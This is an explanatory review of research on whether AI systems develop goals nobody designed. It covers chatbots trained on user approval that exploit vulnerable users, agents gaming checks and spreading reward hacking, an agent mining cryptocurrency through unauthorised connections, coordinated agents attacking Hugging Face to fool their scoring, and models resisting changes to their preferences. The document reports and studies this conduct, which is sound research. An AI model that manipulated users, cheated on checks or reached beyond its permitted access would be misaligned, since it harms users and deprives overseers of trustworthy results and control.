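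In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) tested how much such results depend on the model and the situation. They trained 11 chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on versions of the therapy, advice and politics tasks in which half the users rewarded harmful replies. Larger models exploited those users less in the therapy task (the rank correlation with size was −0.84, on a scale from −1 to 1) but more in the advice and politics tasks (0.81 and 0.72).

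To explain the reversal, the researchers changed the advice task step by step until it resembled the therapy task. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the positive correlation with model size. The results came close to those of the therapy task only when they also described the users' vulnerability explicitly and removed the differences in writing style that had revealed who wanted validation. Larger models seem to respond better to explicit reasons for caution, but they are also better at picking up subtle signs of what a user wants to hear.

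In the therapy task, two models with 7 billion parameters and no safety training exploited users about as much as the smallest chat models did, so size alone did not protect the larger models. Eshuijs and colleagues' training method compares a handful of replies to the same message, so it can strengthen only what a model already writes fairly often, and a safety-trained model rarely recommends drugs. Williams and colleagues' method took the best and worst of 160 conversations with different users in each round, so even a rare harmful reply could enter the training data. Better behaviour could also earn reward, because users in the therapy and advice tasks gave higher ratings to replies that asked them questions. Rewarding user approval is therefore risky, but the amount of harm depends on the model's earlier training, the training method and the situation.

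### What happened with real users

All the users in those experiments were language models, and the evidence from real users is less dramatic. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training at Meta that used the heart emoji people can attach to a chatbot's message. People do this for only about one message in a thousand, so the researchers trained a model to predict which messages would get a heart. They then rewarded a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for predicted hearts as well as for helpfulness and safety.

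In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, giving users' hearts a small weight in the reward raised the rate of hearts by 9.7 per cent, and a larger weight raised it by 28 per cent. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, though the version with the smaller weight lost little helpfulness. Its tone became more cheerful. With too much weight on hearts, the model ended messages with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often leave a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, so these goodbyes may have prompted them to leave one.

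In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Before release, OpenAI had given more weight to the approval of users who tried the update than to the doubts of some expert testers. OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode can't show how much the ratings contributed. It does confirm that a widely used chatbot can become manipulative in tone without its developers intending it.

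### Goals imitated from text

A developer could avoid these incentives by stopping after pretraining, but the pretraining text still reflects the goals of the people who wrote it. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that a model trained on such text learns to infer what a passage's author probably believes and wants, because this helps it predict what comes next. The inferred beliefs and goals then shape the text the model generates, much as a real author's would.

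Andreas illustrates this with an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another, and the rest believe both, including the contradictions. He trained a small language model on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, with no information about who wrote them. Halfway through an article, a probe of the model's activity identified the kind of author with 98 per cent accuracy. When he set the model's initial activity to the average for one kind of author, 89 per cent of what it generated fitted that author's beliefs, even though the model as a whole had no consistent beliefs.

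The evidence for goals in real models is narrower. In one experiment Andreas reviews, GPT-3-era models truthfully answered about 38 per cent of a set of misleading questions. The share rose to 58 per cent when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and fell below 20 per cent when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. The models had apparently learned something about what truthful and untruthful authors write, and the prompt determined which kind they imitated.

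LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* argues that pretraining produces the beginnings of implicit agency in this way and that reinforcement learning strengthens it. It suggests, for example, that models may resist shutdown because the people they imitate don't want to die. Andreas's evidence only partly supports the claim about pretraining. A model that takes on whatever goals the text implies will drop them when the text changes, so it lacks goals that carry across tasks. It could acquire such goals if later training made it write as the same character every time.

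### What training to act costs in prediction

In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared pretrained models with versions further trained on human preferences, as chatbots are. They tested models from the Llama 2 and OLMo families on nine collections of text, including encyclopedia articles, scientific papers, news and conversations with chatbots. The chat versions were consistently worse at predicting the next token, even in chatbot conversations, and further training on the same kinds of text didn't close the gap.

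A separate test measured how many wrong words the models ranked above the right one when predicting the last word of a story passage. The 7-billion-parameter chat model averaged 9.99, compared with 7.62 for its pretrained version, and the share of correct answers fell from 68 to 57 per cent. At 70 billion parameters, the average rose from 6.18 to 8.64, but the share of correct answers fell by only about one percentage point.

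The chat models were much better at predicting their own text. On average, they gave their top choice for the next token a probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for pretrained models. Li and colleagues also collected 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. On average, the most common ten-token phrase for a prompt appeared in 60 of a chat model's 100 answers. Many answers contained the same long phrases in the same order, with varied wording between them. The researchers call these phrases "anchor spans" and suggest they serve as an implicit blueprint for a long answer.

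Li and colleagues argue that the trade-off may be fundamental. A predictor should keep every plausible continuation open, whereas an agent that has to produce a coherent result narrows its options because it needs to know roughly what it will do next. This is plausible, but the experiments don't establish that the models plan. Probes could predict the next few tokens more accurately from a chat model's activity, but this would be true of any model that writes more predictable text. Li and colleagues also didn't intervene on the supposed blueprint, so their evidence of planning is weaker than the evidence from other studies of rhymes and articles. The loss of accuracy could also come from ordinary forgetting, which often happens when a network trains on new material.

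Training for chat made these models less accurate at predicting text, so a developer who needs accurate probabilities has a practical reason to use the pretrained model.

### Reward for correct answers

A developer can also reward a model without needing users to approve of its answers. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, did this in early 2025 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that the company started from a pretrained model and skipped the usual stage of training on example answers. Fixed rules rewarded the model for correct answers, checked for instance by running its code, and for putting its reasoning in the required format. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model learned to reason well without being shown how, although its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek corrected this in the final version by adding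 examples of readable reasoning and a reward for sticking to one language.

The mixture of languages is a small example of a result nobody designed. The reward depended on the answer and the format, so training did not discourage reasoning that people found hard to follow. But the reasoning still served the goal the developers had chosen, and the reward did not encourage the model to influence anyone.

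Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that models trained this way reasoned in ways their pretrained versions already could. The range of problems a model could solve often narrowed as training went on, and six popular training algorithms gave similar results. Learning from a stronger model's reasoning, however, could add new ways of reasoning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can go beyond the pretrained model's abilities if it follows a curriculum, a deliberate sequence of tasks. The earlier finding may therefore apply more to the training methods of the time than to reinforcement learning in general.

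Whether reinforcement learning creates an ability or only draws out an existing one matters less in practice than it might seem. Suppose a pretrained model finds a line of reasoning once in 200 attempts. Over 500 attempts it has about a 92 per cent chance of finding it at least once, so in one sense it already has the ability. If training raises the rate to one attempt in two, someone who asks a single question will see what looks like a different system. The same would apply to any tendency to scheme or to pursue a goal persistently. If reinforcement learning only draws out what a model learned in pretraining, then a pretrained model already has the tendencies that make up an agent, but a developer who never rewards them may rarely see them.

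A model rewarded for correct answers may learn to pass an imperfect check without doing the task. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied models that learned to cheat in this way during realistic training. According to Eshuijs and colleagues' summary, this cheating led to broader misbehaviour, both in safety tests and when the models acted as agents. Some countermeasures worked, including more varied safety training. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, harmful habits learned in one setting often appeared in others. These findings are relevant to whether goals that nobody designed can carry over from one task to another, but a general willingness to cheat or please does not amount to a consistent goal.

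### Which signals led to steering

In these experiments, systems came to influence people or data when their scores depended on something their outputs had changed. User approval is the clearest example. Rewarding accurate predictions can have the same effect if the predictions alter later data and some part of the training process selects for the results. Training a model to predict fixed documents doesn't reward this influence, and rewarding correct answers mainly shapes the model's own reasoning, unless the model can tamper with how its answers are checked. This is why LawZero proposes to train a system only to estimate whether statements are true.

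Evidence from real users indicates that rewarding approval makes a chatbot more ingratiating. The selective exploitation of vulnerable users and the false booking claims appeared only in simulations. Training meant only to improve a predictor also led it to change what it was predicting, which would be the most serious problem for Karnofsky's proposal, but this too was found only in simulation. In the Meta and OpenAI cases, the companies deliberately rewarded a response from users, so the part they didn't design was mostly how the models got that response.

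## Measurements of how consistently models pursue goals

If goal-directedness is a by-product of training, more capable models should bring about the same kind of outcome more reliably, in more settings and over longer tasks. But success alone is poor evidence of goal-directedness, because more capable models do better at almost everything. A beginner and a grandmaster may be equally keen to win a chess game, though the grandmaster wins far more often. Behavioural measures of goal-directedness therefore have to separate it from skill.

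### Predicting behaviour from a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG is how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by assuming it chooses at random.

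In their example, a mouse can go left or right, there is cheese on one side, and the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The assumption that it wants cheese doesn't yet give a prediction, because the mouse could be more or less good at getting it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every possible level of success. For each level, they take the most random behaviour that achieves it, so that they assume nothing about the mouse beyond its goal and its success rate. For a single choice, this behaviour gives each option a probability proportional to exp(βU), where U is the option's expected value for the goal and β is how strongly the system favours better options. If there are k options, then

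MEG = the maximum over β of the average of [ log p(chosen option) − log(1/k) ].

If cheese is worth 1 and no cheese is worth −1, the best-fitting β gives the cheese side a probability of 0.8. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so its MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would get 0.69, the highest possible score for a choice between two options. So would a mouse that always fled from it, because its behaviour is just as easy to predict from where the cheese is. A mouse that moved at random would get zero.

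A system always scores zero for an outcome it can't affect. During pretraining, a language model can't affect the documents it predicts, so it has no goal-directedness towards their content. If researchers don't know a system's goal, they can search a range of possible goals for the one that best predicts its behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues suggest doing this for a recommender system suspected of influencing its users' preferences in some unknown way. They tested the measure with both known and unknown goals in a small grid world, where an agent had to reach a target without falling off a cliff. Scores for the known goal fell as the agent's moves became more random. They also fell when the target was larger, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it.

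A system's MEG score depends heavily on which outcomes are examined. If the range of goals is wide enough, any system that never acts at random is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so measuring a language model against the text it writes would tell us little. A system can also score well without planning. The predictor that consisted of two numbers, in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues, would do so if it always gave the guess that made its environment easier to predict. MEG also doesn't separate goal-directedness from skill, so a score of 0.19 could belong to a mouse that barely tries or to a hungry one with a poor sense of smell.

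### How fully models use their skills

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, addressed this by comparing a model with itself. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

(actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its skills − random score).

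In one task, a model had to choose two blocks from a set of three to five and build the tallest possible tower. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement was off by about 10 per cent on average, so a careful builder would measure each block several times. The researchers separately tested how well the model could estimate the height of a single block, then simulated the towers it would build if it measured that well every time. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the simulated towers 17 cm and the model's actual towers 16.5 cm. The actual towers are 1.5 cm taller than random ones and the simulated towers are 2 cm taller, so the model's goal-directedness is 1.5/2, or 0.75. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1, because the simulation is based on its own measuring ability.

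In other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In some, it also had to build the towers, while one action in five went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupted it. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025. Most didn't make full use of their skills, and every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but continued without doing so. GPT-4o could build a specified pair of towers almost perfectly, but in the larger task it did no better than models that were worse at building.

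The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks and in a test of whether they would rebuild a tower that kept falling down, so the measure seems to reflect something fairly general about each model. Telling one model to "really go for it" raised its performance, but not to the level its skills allowed. The results depend on the assumption that a small task needs less motivation than a large one. The researchers also measured only how well models pursued the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained a model to give short answers or finish quickly, and a model with those aims would seem to lack goal-directedness.

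### Judging a model by its own map

A model can also fail because it has misunderstood its situation. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to allow for this by examining the model's internal representations as well as its behaviour. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the full layout of each maze as text and had it move to a goal square. It chose good moves less often in larger mazes and those with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference.

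Arghal and colleagues trained a probe to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The reconstructions were about 70 per cent accurate and usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, an average of 58 per cent would have been right in the reconstructed one. The researchers take this as a sign that many of the failures came from an inaccurate internal picture of the maze and not from a lack of goal-directedness. Some of the matches are probably coincidences, since there are only four possible moves and often more than one of them is good. The causal evidence is also weak. Replacing internal activity changed the model's moves only when the researchers did it in every layer at once, so they can't yet say that the model uses the map they found to choose its moves.

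In some mazes, the model collected keys it didn't need, although nobody had given it that goal. When a key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model always fetched it and reached the goal. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves took it towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one contained a useless key, it collected the key about two thirds of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, this is a small example of training giving a model a tendency to pursue something that the current task doesn't reward, though it may be closer to a habit than to a goal.

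### Consistent and inconsistent errors

On Carlsmith's account a dangerous planner sticks to its plan, so it matters whether capable models fail in the same way each time, as they might if they were pursuing the wrong goal, or in a different way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied this in research for a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They gave models the same task many times and split the error into two parts:

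error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average output is from the correct one, and variance is how much its outputs scatter around their average. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

Suppose a model has to give the probability that a true statement is true, so the correct output is 1. Half the time it answers 0.6 and half the time 0.8. Its average answer is 0.7, which is 0.3 too low, so its squared bias is 0.09. Its variance is 0.01, which makes the total error 0.10 and the error-incoherence 0.01/0.10, or 0.1. Another model answers 1 nine times out of ten and 0 once. Its average is 0.9, so its squared bias is 0.01, but its variance is 0.09 and its error-incoherence is 0.9. Both models have the same total error, but the first model's answers are always too low, while the second's are usually right and occasionally completely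 wrong.

The main experiments used reasoning models from mid-2025: Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairing real software, and answering questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. For each attempted repair, the researchers recorded which of the software's tests passed. They usually collected at least 30 attempts per question.

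In every setting, error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions take longer, which could explain the pattern, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer than usual reasoning were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were more incoherent. When the researchers told models to think for longer, error-incoherence fell slightly for all except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers reduced it much more. In the example above, averaging ten answers from the erratic model would cut its variance to 0.009 and its error-incoherence to about 0.47. An agent that acts in the world usually can't average several attempts, because it can't undo the first one.

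Model size had no consistent effect on how incoherent the models' errors were. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on all kinds of question, and their errors on easy questions were less incoherent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, but the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, which means they improved faster at aiming for the right point than at moving towards it reliably.

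Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objects that error-incoherence has little to do with the ordinary meaning of incoherence. A model with tiny variance and even tinier bias would hardly ever fail, yet nearly all its error would count as incoherent. A broken model that always gave the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also argues that in most of the experiments larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones, and that the small networks were biased because they lacked ability, not because they had a different aim.

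In a reply to the post, the researchers accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of their writing had overstated what the results meant for alignment. In a revised summary, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship with model size as inconsistent and the effect of longer reasoning as their most robust finding. *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* suggests that this effect may arise because a long argument can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one can, so longer attempts would vary more regardless of the model.

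The method is also better at finding mistakes than goals. A model that consistently believes something false has a high bias without pursuing anything, and a model that hides its aims by answering every test question correctly has no error to analyse. Calculating bias also requires tasks with a known right answer, which rarely exists where a hidden goal would matter. For open-ended questions about disconnection, the researchers could measure only how much the answers varied. Sonnet 4 answered one of these questions differently nearly every time, which is some evidence against a settled wish to stay switched on, at least in what the model says about itself.

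### Preferences between outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used a different method and reported that larger models become more coherent. They repeatedly showed 23 language models two statements about the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked which they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers drew on 500 statements, asked each question in both orders and combined the answers. They then gave every outcome x a value with a mean μ and a variance σ², chosen so that the probability of preferring x to y came as close as possible to

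Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If one such scale can predict choices that the researchers left out when fitting it, the model's preferences are coherent in this sense.

The scale fitted larger models' preferences better. The largest models preferred outcome A to B, B to C, and C to A in less than 1 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent for answers chosen by coin toss. Larger models also valued a gamble closer to the average value of its possible results, and tended to value a situation by what it was likely to lead to. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models chose the option they had ranked highest more than 60 per cent of the time.

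Developers clearly did not intend some of these preferences. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also more opposed to future changes in their preferences. These rankings would be evidence of undesigned goals that carry across tasks if they guided models' behavior.

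Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models' preferences act as incentives. They repeated the choice experiment with seven newer models and again found coherent preferences. A preference scale fitted to the models' choices predicted 94 per cent of held-out choices. They then had the models write essays, grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translate from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes highly and others near the bottom. Other language models judged the entries without seeing the sponsor's promise.

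Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, since explicitly asking them to try hard produced the better entry 77 per cent of the time. According to *Do LLMs have desires*, a post about the experiment, a similar appeal had no effect on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming, so the researchers had to find tasks where effort mattered. When winning would fund something plainly harmful, the models' entries won only about 40 per cent of the time against entries written with no sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman had picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to oppose. The values that affected the models' work may therefore have been ones that developers intended, while the unintended preferences had no measurable effect.

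Models' preferences may also be less orderly than they seem. If a model prefers a treaty that slows a rare bird's decline over a new concert hall, it should also prefer a treaty that fully restores the bird's numbers. In *Incoherent Values*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) made 100 sets of seven such statements, ordered from weakest to strongest, and compared each statement with 30 unrelated ones. A model passed a comparison if strengthening the statement never made the model less likely to choose it over the unrelated one. Models passed about 60 per cent of the time on average. They nearly always chose the stronger of two statements from the same set, so they did understand the order.

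The pass rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models did not rise steadily with size, and reasoning before answering helped at every size.

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 59% |

The test is strict in that one small dip anywhere in the seven steps counts as a failure, but lenient in that a model that always chose the treaty, however weak the treaty was, would pass. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, 80 per cent, and its choices changed little as the statements grew stronger. The pass rate therefore partly measures how firmly a model takes sides. Ajayi and colleagues found that the strength of a statement helped predict nearly every model's choices, so the preferences are real tendencies, but a single scale of value describes them only roughly.

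Reasoning may also change what models prefer. *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates* quotes Mazeika as saying that when models reason first, the rates at which they trade one group's lives for another's move much closer to one to one. The most alarming preferences may therefore be snap judgements that models drop after reasoning.

### Whether the findings conflict

Mazeika and colleagues found that preferences seemed to become more coherent with scale, while Hägele and colleagues found that errors on hard tasks did not. These results do not necessarily conflict, because the two studies measured different things. Mazeika and colleagues combined many answers to each question before looking for a pattern, which removes much of the variation that Hägele and colleagues measured. They also asked models for a single letter, whereas Hägele and colleagues found that errors were most incoherent after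 long reasoning or many actions. Both studies found that larger models are more consistent on easy questions.

The same model could easily rank outcomes in much the same order whenever someone asks, and still go wrong in a different way each time it spends hours on a difficult job. Variation between attempts also does not rule out a goal, because an agent can try different routes to the same end. Neither study tested whether a model works towards an outcome of its own across many different tasks, as the stronger versions of the claim about emergent agency require.

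The experiment by Zhou and Ackerman comes closest to such a test, and it found nothing. But it covered only short pieces of writing, and a model may have doubted that the sponsor existed. Everitt and colleagues found that many models didn't fully pursue even the goals in their prompts. Together, these results look more like the weaker kinds of goal-directedness that Grace described than like the single-minded pursuit of one outcome. However, the models in the studies by Everitt and Hägele date from 2025 or earlier, and companies are working hard to make systems that stay on task for longer.

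### Assistants and base models

Nearly all the models in these experiments had been trained further to act as assistants or agents. A company that trains a model to follow instructions wants it to pursue the goal in the prompt, so a high score on Everitt and colleagues' measure could be what the developers intended. Coherent preferences could come from the same training. Mazeika and colleagues found that models from different developers have more similar preferences the larger they are, and suggest overlapping pretraining data as the cause. But companies also train their assistants towards similar standards, which could produce the same result.

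Hägele and colleagues argue that a language model is not an optimizer until someone trains it to be one. One of their reasons is that optimizers are a tiny fraction of all possible systems. RobertM points out in a post that systems that write grammatical English are also a tiny fraction, yet training produces them easily.

Ajayi and colleagues tested one model that had only been through pretraining, the base version of GLM-4.5. It passed 10 per cent of their comparisons, while the assistant version, which had further training, passed 71 per cent with reasoning and 80 per cent without. This suggests that most of the order in the assistant's preferences came from the later training. But the researchers scored the base model from its probabilities instead of its written answers, and small dips probably show up more often in such finely graded scores. The base model also tended to favour stronger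 statements in 87 per cent of comparisons, more than the assistant did with or without reasoning, so pretraining may have given it rough preferences that further training made firmer.

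## Unplanned conduct by systems that were built as agents

Developers usually built the AI agents involved in incidents to act, so the undesigned part of an incident is more likely to be an aim, or cooperation between systems, than the planning. Even so, commentators often cite these incidents as proof of emergent agency. One advantage the incidents have over the experiments on models' preferences is that nobody arranged them to see what the system would do.

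### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

*Let It Flow* (2025), a research team's paper on its AI agent ROME, reports that during training an agent opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer, and that hardware meant for training mined cryptocurrency. According to the paper, the prompts did not ask for either activity and the tasks did not require them. The team was alerted when Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from its training servers. It first suspected a faulty setting or an intruder, but the violations recurred over several runs. When the team checked the times against its own records, the violations consistently coincided with episodes in which an agent was using tools and running code.

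The team clearly wanted a system that plans, although it did not intend the mining. ROME stands for "ROME is Obviously an Agentic ModEl". The researchers started from an existing language model and trained it further on about 500 billion tokens, mostly of programming tasks. They then trained it on about 300 billion tokens of records showing how stronger models had acted in simulated environments, to teach it to "form intentions, maintain goals over time" and explore its options efficiently. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on about 2,000 tasks whose results software could check.

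It is much less clear what the agent was trying to do. *Let It Flow* calls the acts "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. The phrase is ambiguous. In writing on AI risk, a system pursues an instrumental goal because it helps with some other goal, whereas a side effect is something the system wasn't pursuing at all. The account of the incident doesn't quote any of the agent's reasoning or identify its task.

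Some press reports attributed a motive to ROME anyway. Crypto News Australia's *Alibaba-Linked AI Agent ROME Attempts Crypto Mining and Network Tunnelling During Training* said that ROME's optimisation process had identified extra computing power and money as useful for its objectives. The paper's account of the incident contains no evidence for this. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* described an agent that "went rogue" and took up mining to earn money on the side. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) didn't attribute a motive to the agent, but it presented the incident alongside the theory that powerful AI systems will seek survival and power whatever their mission.

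That theory could be right about this agent, but other explanations fit the same facts. Intruders often use hijacked servers to mine cryptocurrency, and the internet text used to train models describes many such cases, so the agent may have been reproducing a familiar pattern. Reinforcement learning also involves trying varied actions, and if mining didn't lower the score for an episode, training would have done little to discourage it. A later post on X, attributed to Alibaba, offered the more innocent explanation that the model had been asked to investigate unusually high processor use on a server and had simulated a mining program to create a suspicious process. The post also said that the episode had no effect outside an isolated test environment, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of outside connections.

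ROME may not have been the agent responsible. The paper attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning, but describes it in a section on preparing training data. Much of that data came from other models acting in the same kind of environment.

A record of the agent connecting the mining to its task would be better evidence of a motive, as would a test showing that it stopped mining once it had all the resources it could use. Without either, the incident is weak evidence that the agent wanted money or computing power, though it is good evidence that training an agent can produce harmful conduct nobody asked for. LawZero also cites the incident.

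### Joint projects among agents that nobody had connected

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on a test of cybersecurity skills, and intended each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident, and were able to read what the agents had written while reasoning.

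Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the permitted way. The test's designers had included such tasks by mistake, and estimate that they make up 30 to 40 per cent of the total. An agent with an impossible task could pass only by fooling the automatic scoring, so agents with different tasks had a reason to work on the same problem. They began by asking one another for help, and within two days had organised several large projects. One agent became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all assignments between agents. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to it. The agents also developed rules about who was in charge of a piece of work and who could veto it, but didn't always follow them.

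The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects. METR used an AI system to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, but had no time to check the results carefully. The system classified 97 as wanting information about the scoring or access to it, and 66 as having a broader interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or login details. The agents expected the scoring to include a check on how they had reached their answers, but OpenAI hadn't switched one on, so much of this effort was unnecessary.

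These agents' records are much stronger evidence than the mining incident for the theory that planners seek resources, because many of the agents wrote down why wider access would be useful. They showed some strategic awareness in Carlsmith's sense, since they reasoned about what more access to real computer systems would let them do. Written reasoning can misrepresent how a model reaches a decision, but here it matched what the agents went on to do over several days. Many also recognised that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part because it judged the attack malicious, but such refusals were rare.

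The agents' final aim was less surprising, because OpenAI had given them a test to pass and they were trying to pass it, though by forbidden means. Their willingness to help one another is harder to explain this way. Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn from the results. Agents acting as recruiters looked for volunteers with little computing budget left. One agent that still had a large budget hesitated, and agreed only after others urged it to and it had concluded that its own chances of passing were probably close to zero.

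The agents' cooperation could reflect an aim that nobody designed, or a habit that was trained deliberately but appeared where it wasn't intended. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, but the agreed scope of the investigation didn't allow them to pursue this. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of a single research model. Copies that face similar problems are likely to have similar ideas, and METR suggests that this may be why they could understand one another's very terse messages. Their cooperation is therefore less surprising than cooperation between 1,200 different systems would be.

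The investigation had other limits. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, although METR states that, except where noted, the company removed nothing important to the conclusions. The records were so long that the investigators had to rely on AI to read most of them. They mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about.

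The incident at OpenAI comes close to Carlsmith's case of modules that together behave like an agent, because the group carried out projects that no one had planned for it. But each member was already an agent, and the group's plans came largely from those its members made and shared. Similar self-organisation would be more surprising in a collection of systems that only answered questions.

### How cheating spreads between agents

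Agents in a group can also start behaving alike without a joint plan. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work, and they could cheat by passing an automated check without properly doing the task. When the instructions said that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round, before there was anything in the record to copy. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated.

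Labelling a cheat as rejected in the record did little to deter agents, and most still copied it. The effect also carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of those without one.

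Copying is enough to explain most of these results, and an agent can copy a neighbour without sharing its goal. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI. METR identified 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90 per cent of them quickly joined in. Some had worked out how the attack might help them, but others had only a vague hope of finding something useful. The joint projects at OpenAI did involve division of labour and long-term planning, which copying alone can't explain, but the number of agents that took part may reflect imitation more than how many would have chosen such a project independently.

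### How much cheating varies between models

Recent tests don't fit the idea that cheating is a fixed by-product of capability, which would mean that the most capable models cheat the most and that equally capable models cheat about equally often. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

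| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable models available, had the lowest cheating rate of the 20 models that Gray Swan tested. The seven lowest rates were all from OpenAI and Anthropic models. The differences are too large for cheating to follow automatically from the ability to carry out tasks, and they suggest that developers' training choices have a considerable effect. But the rates don't show which choices matter, and a model may also behave better because it recognises a test.

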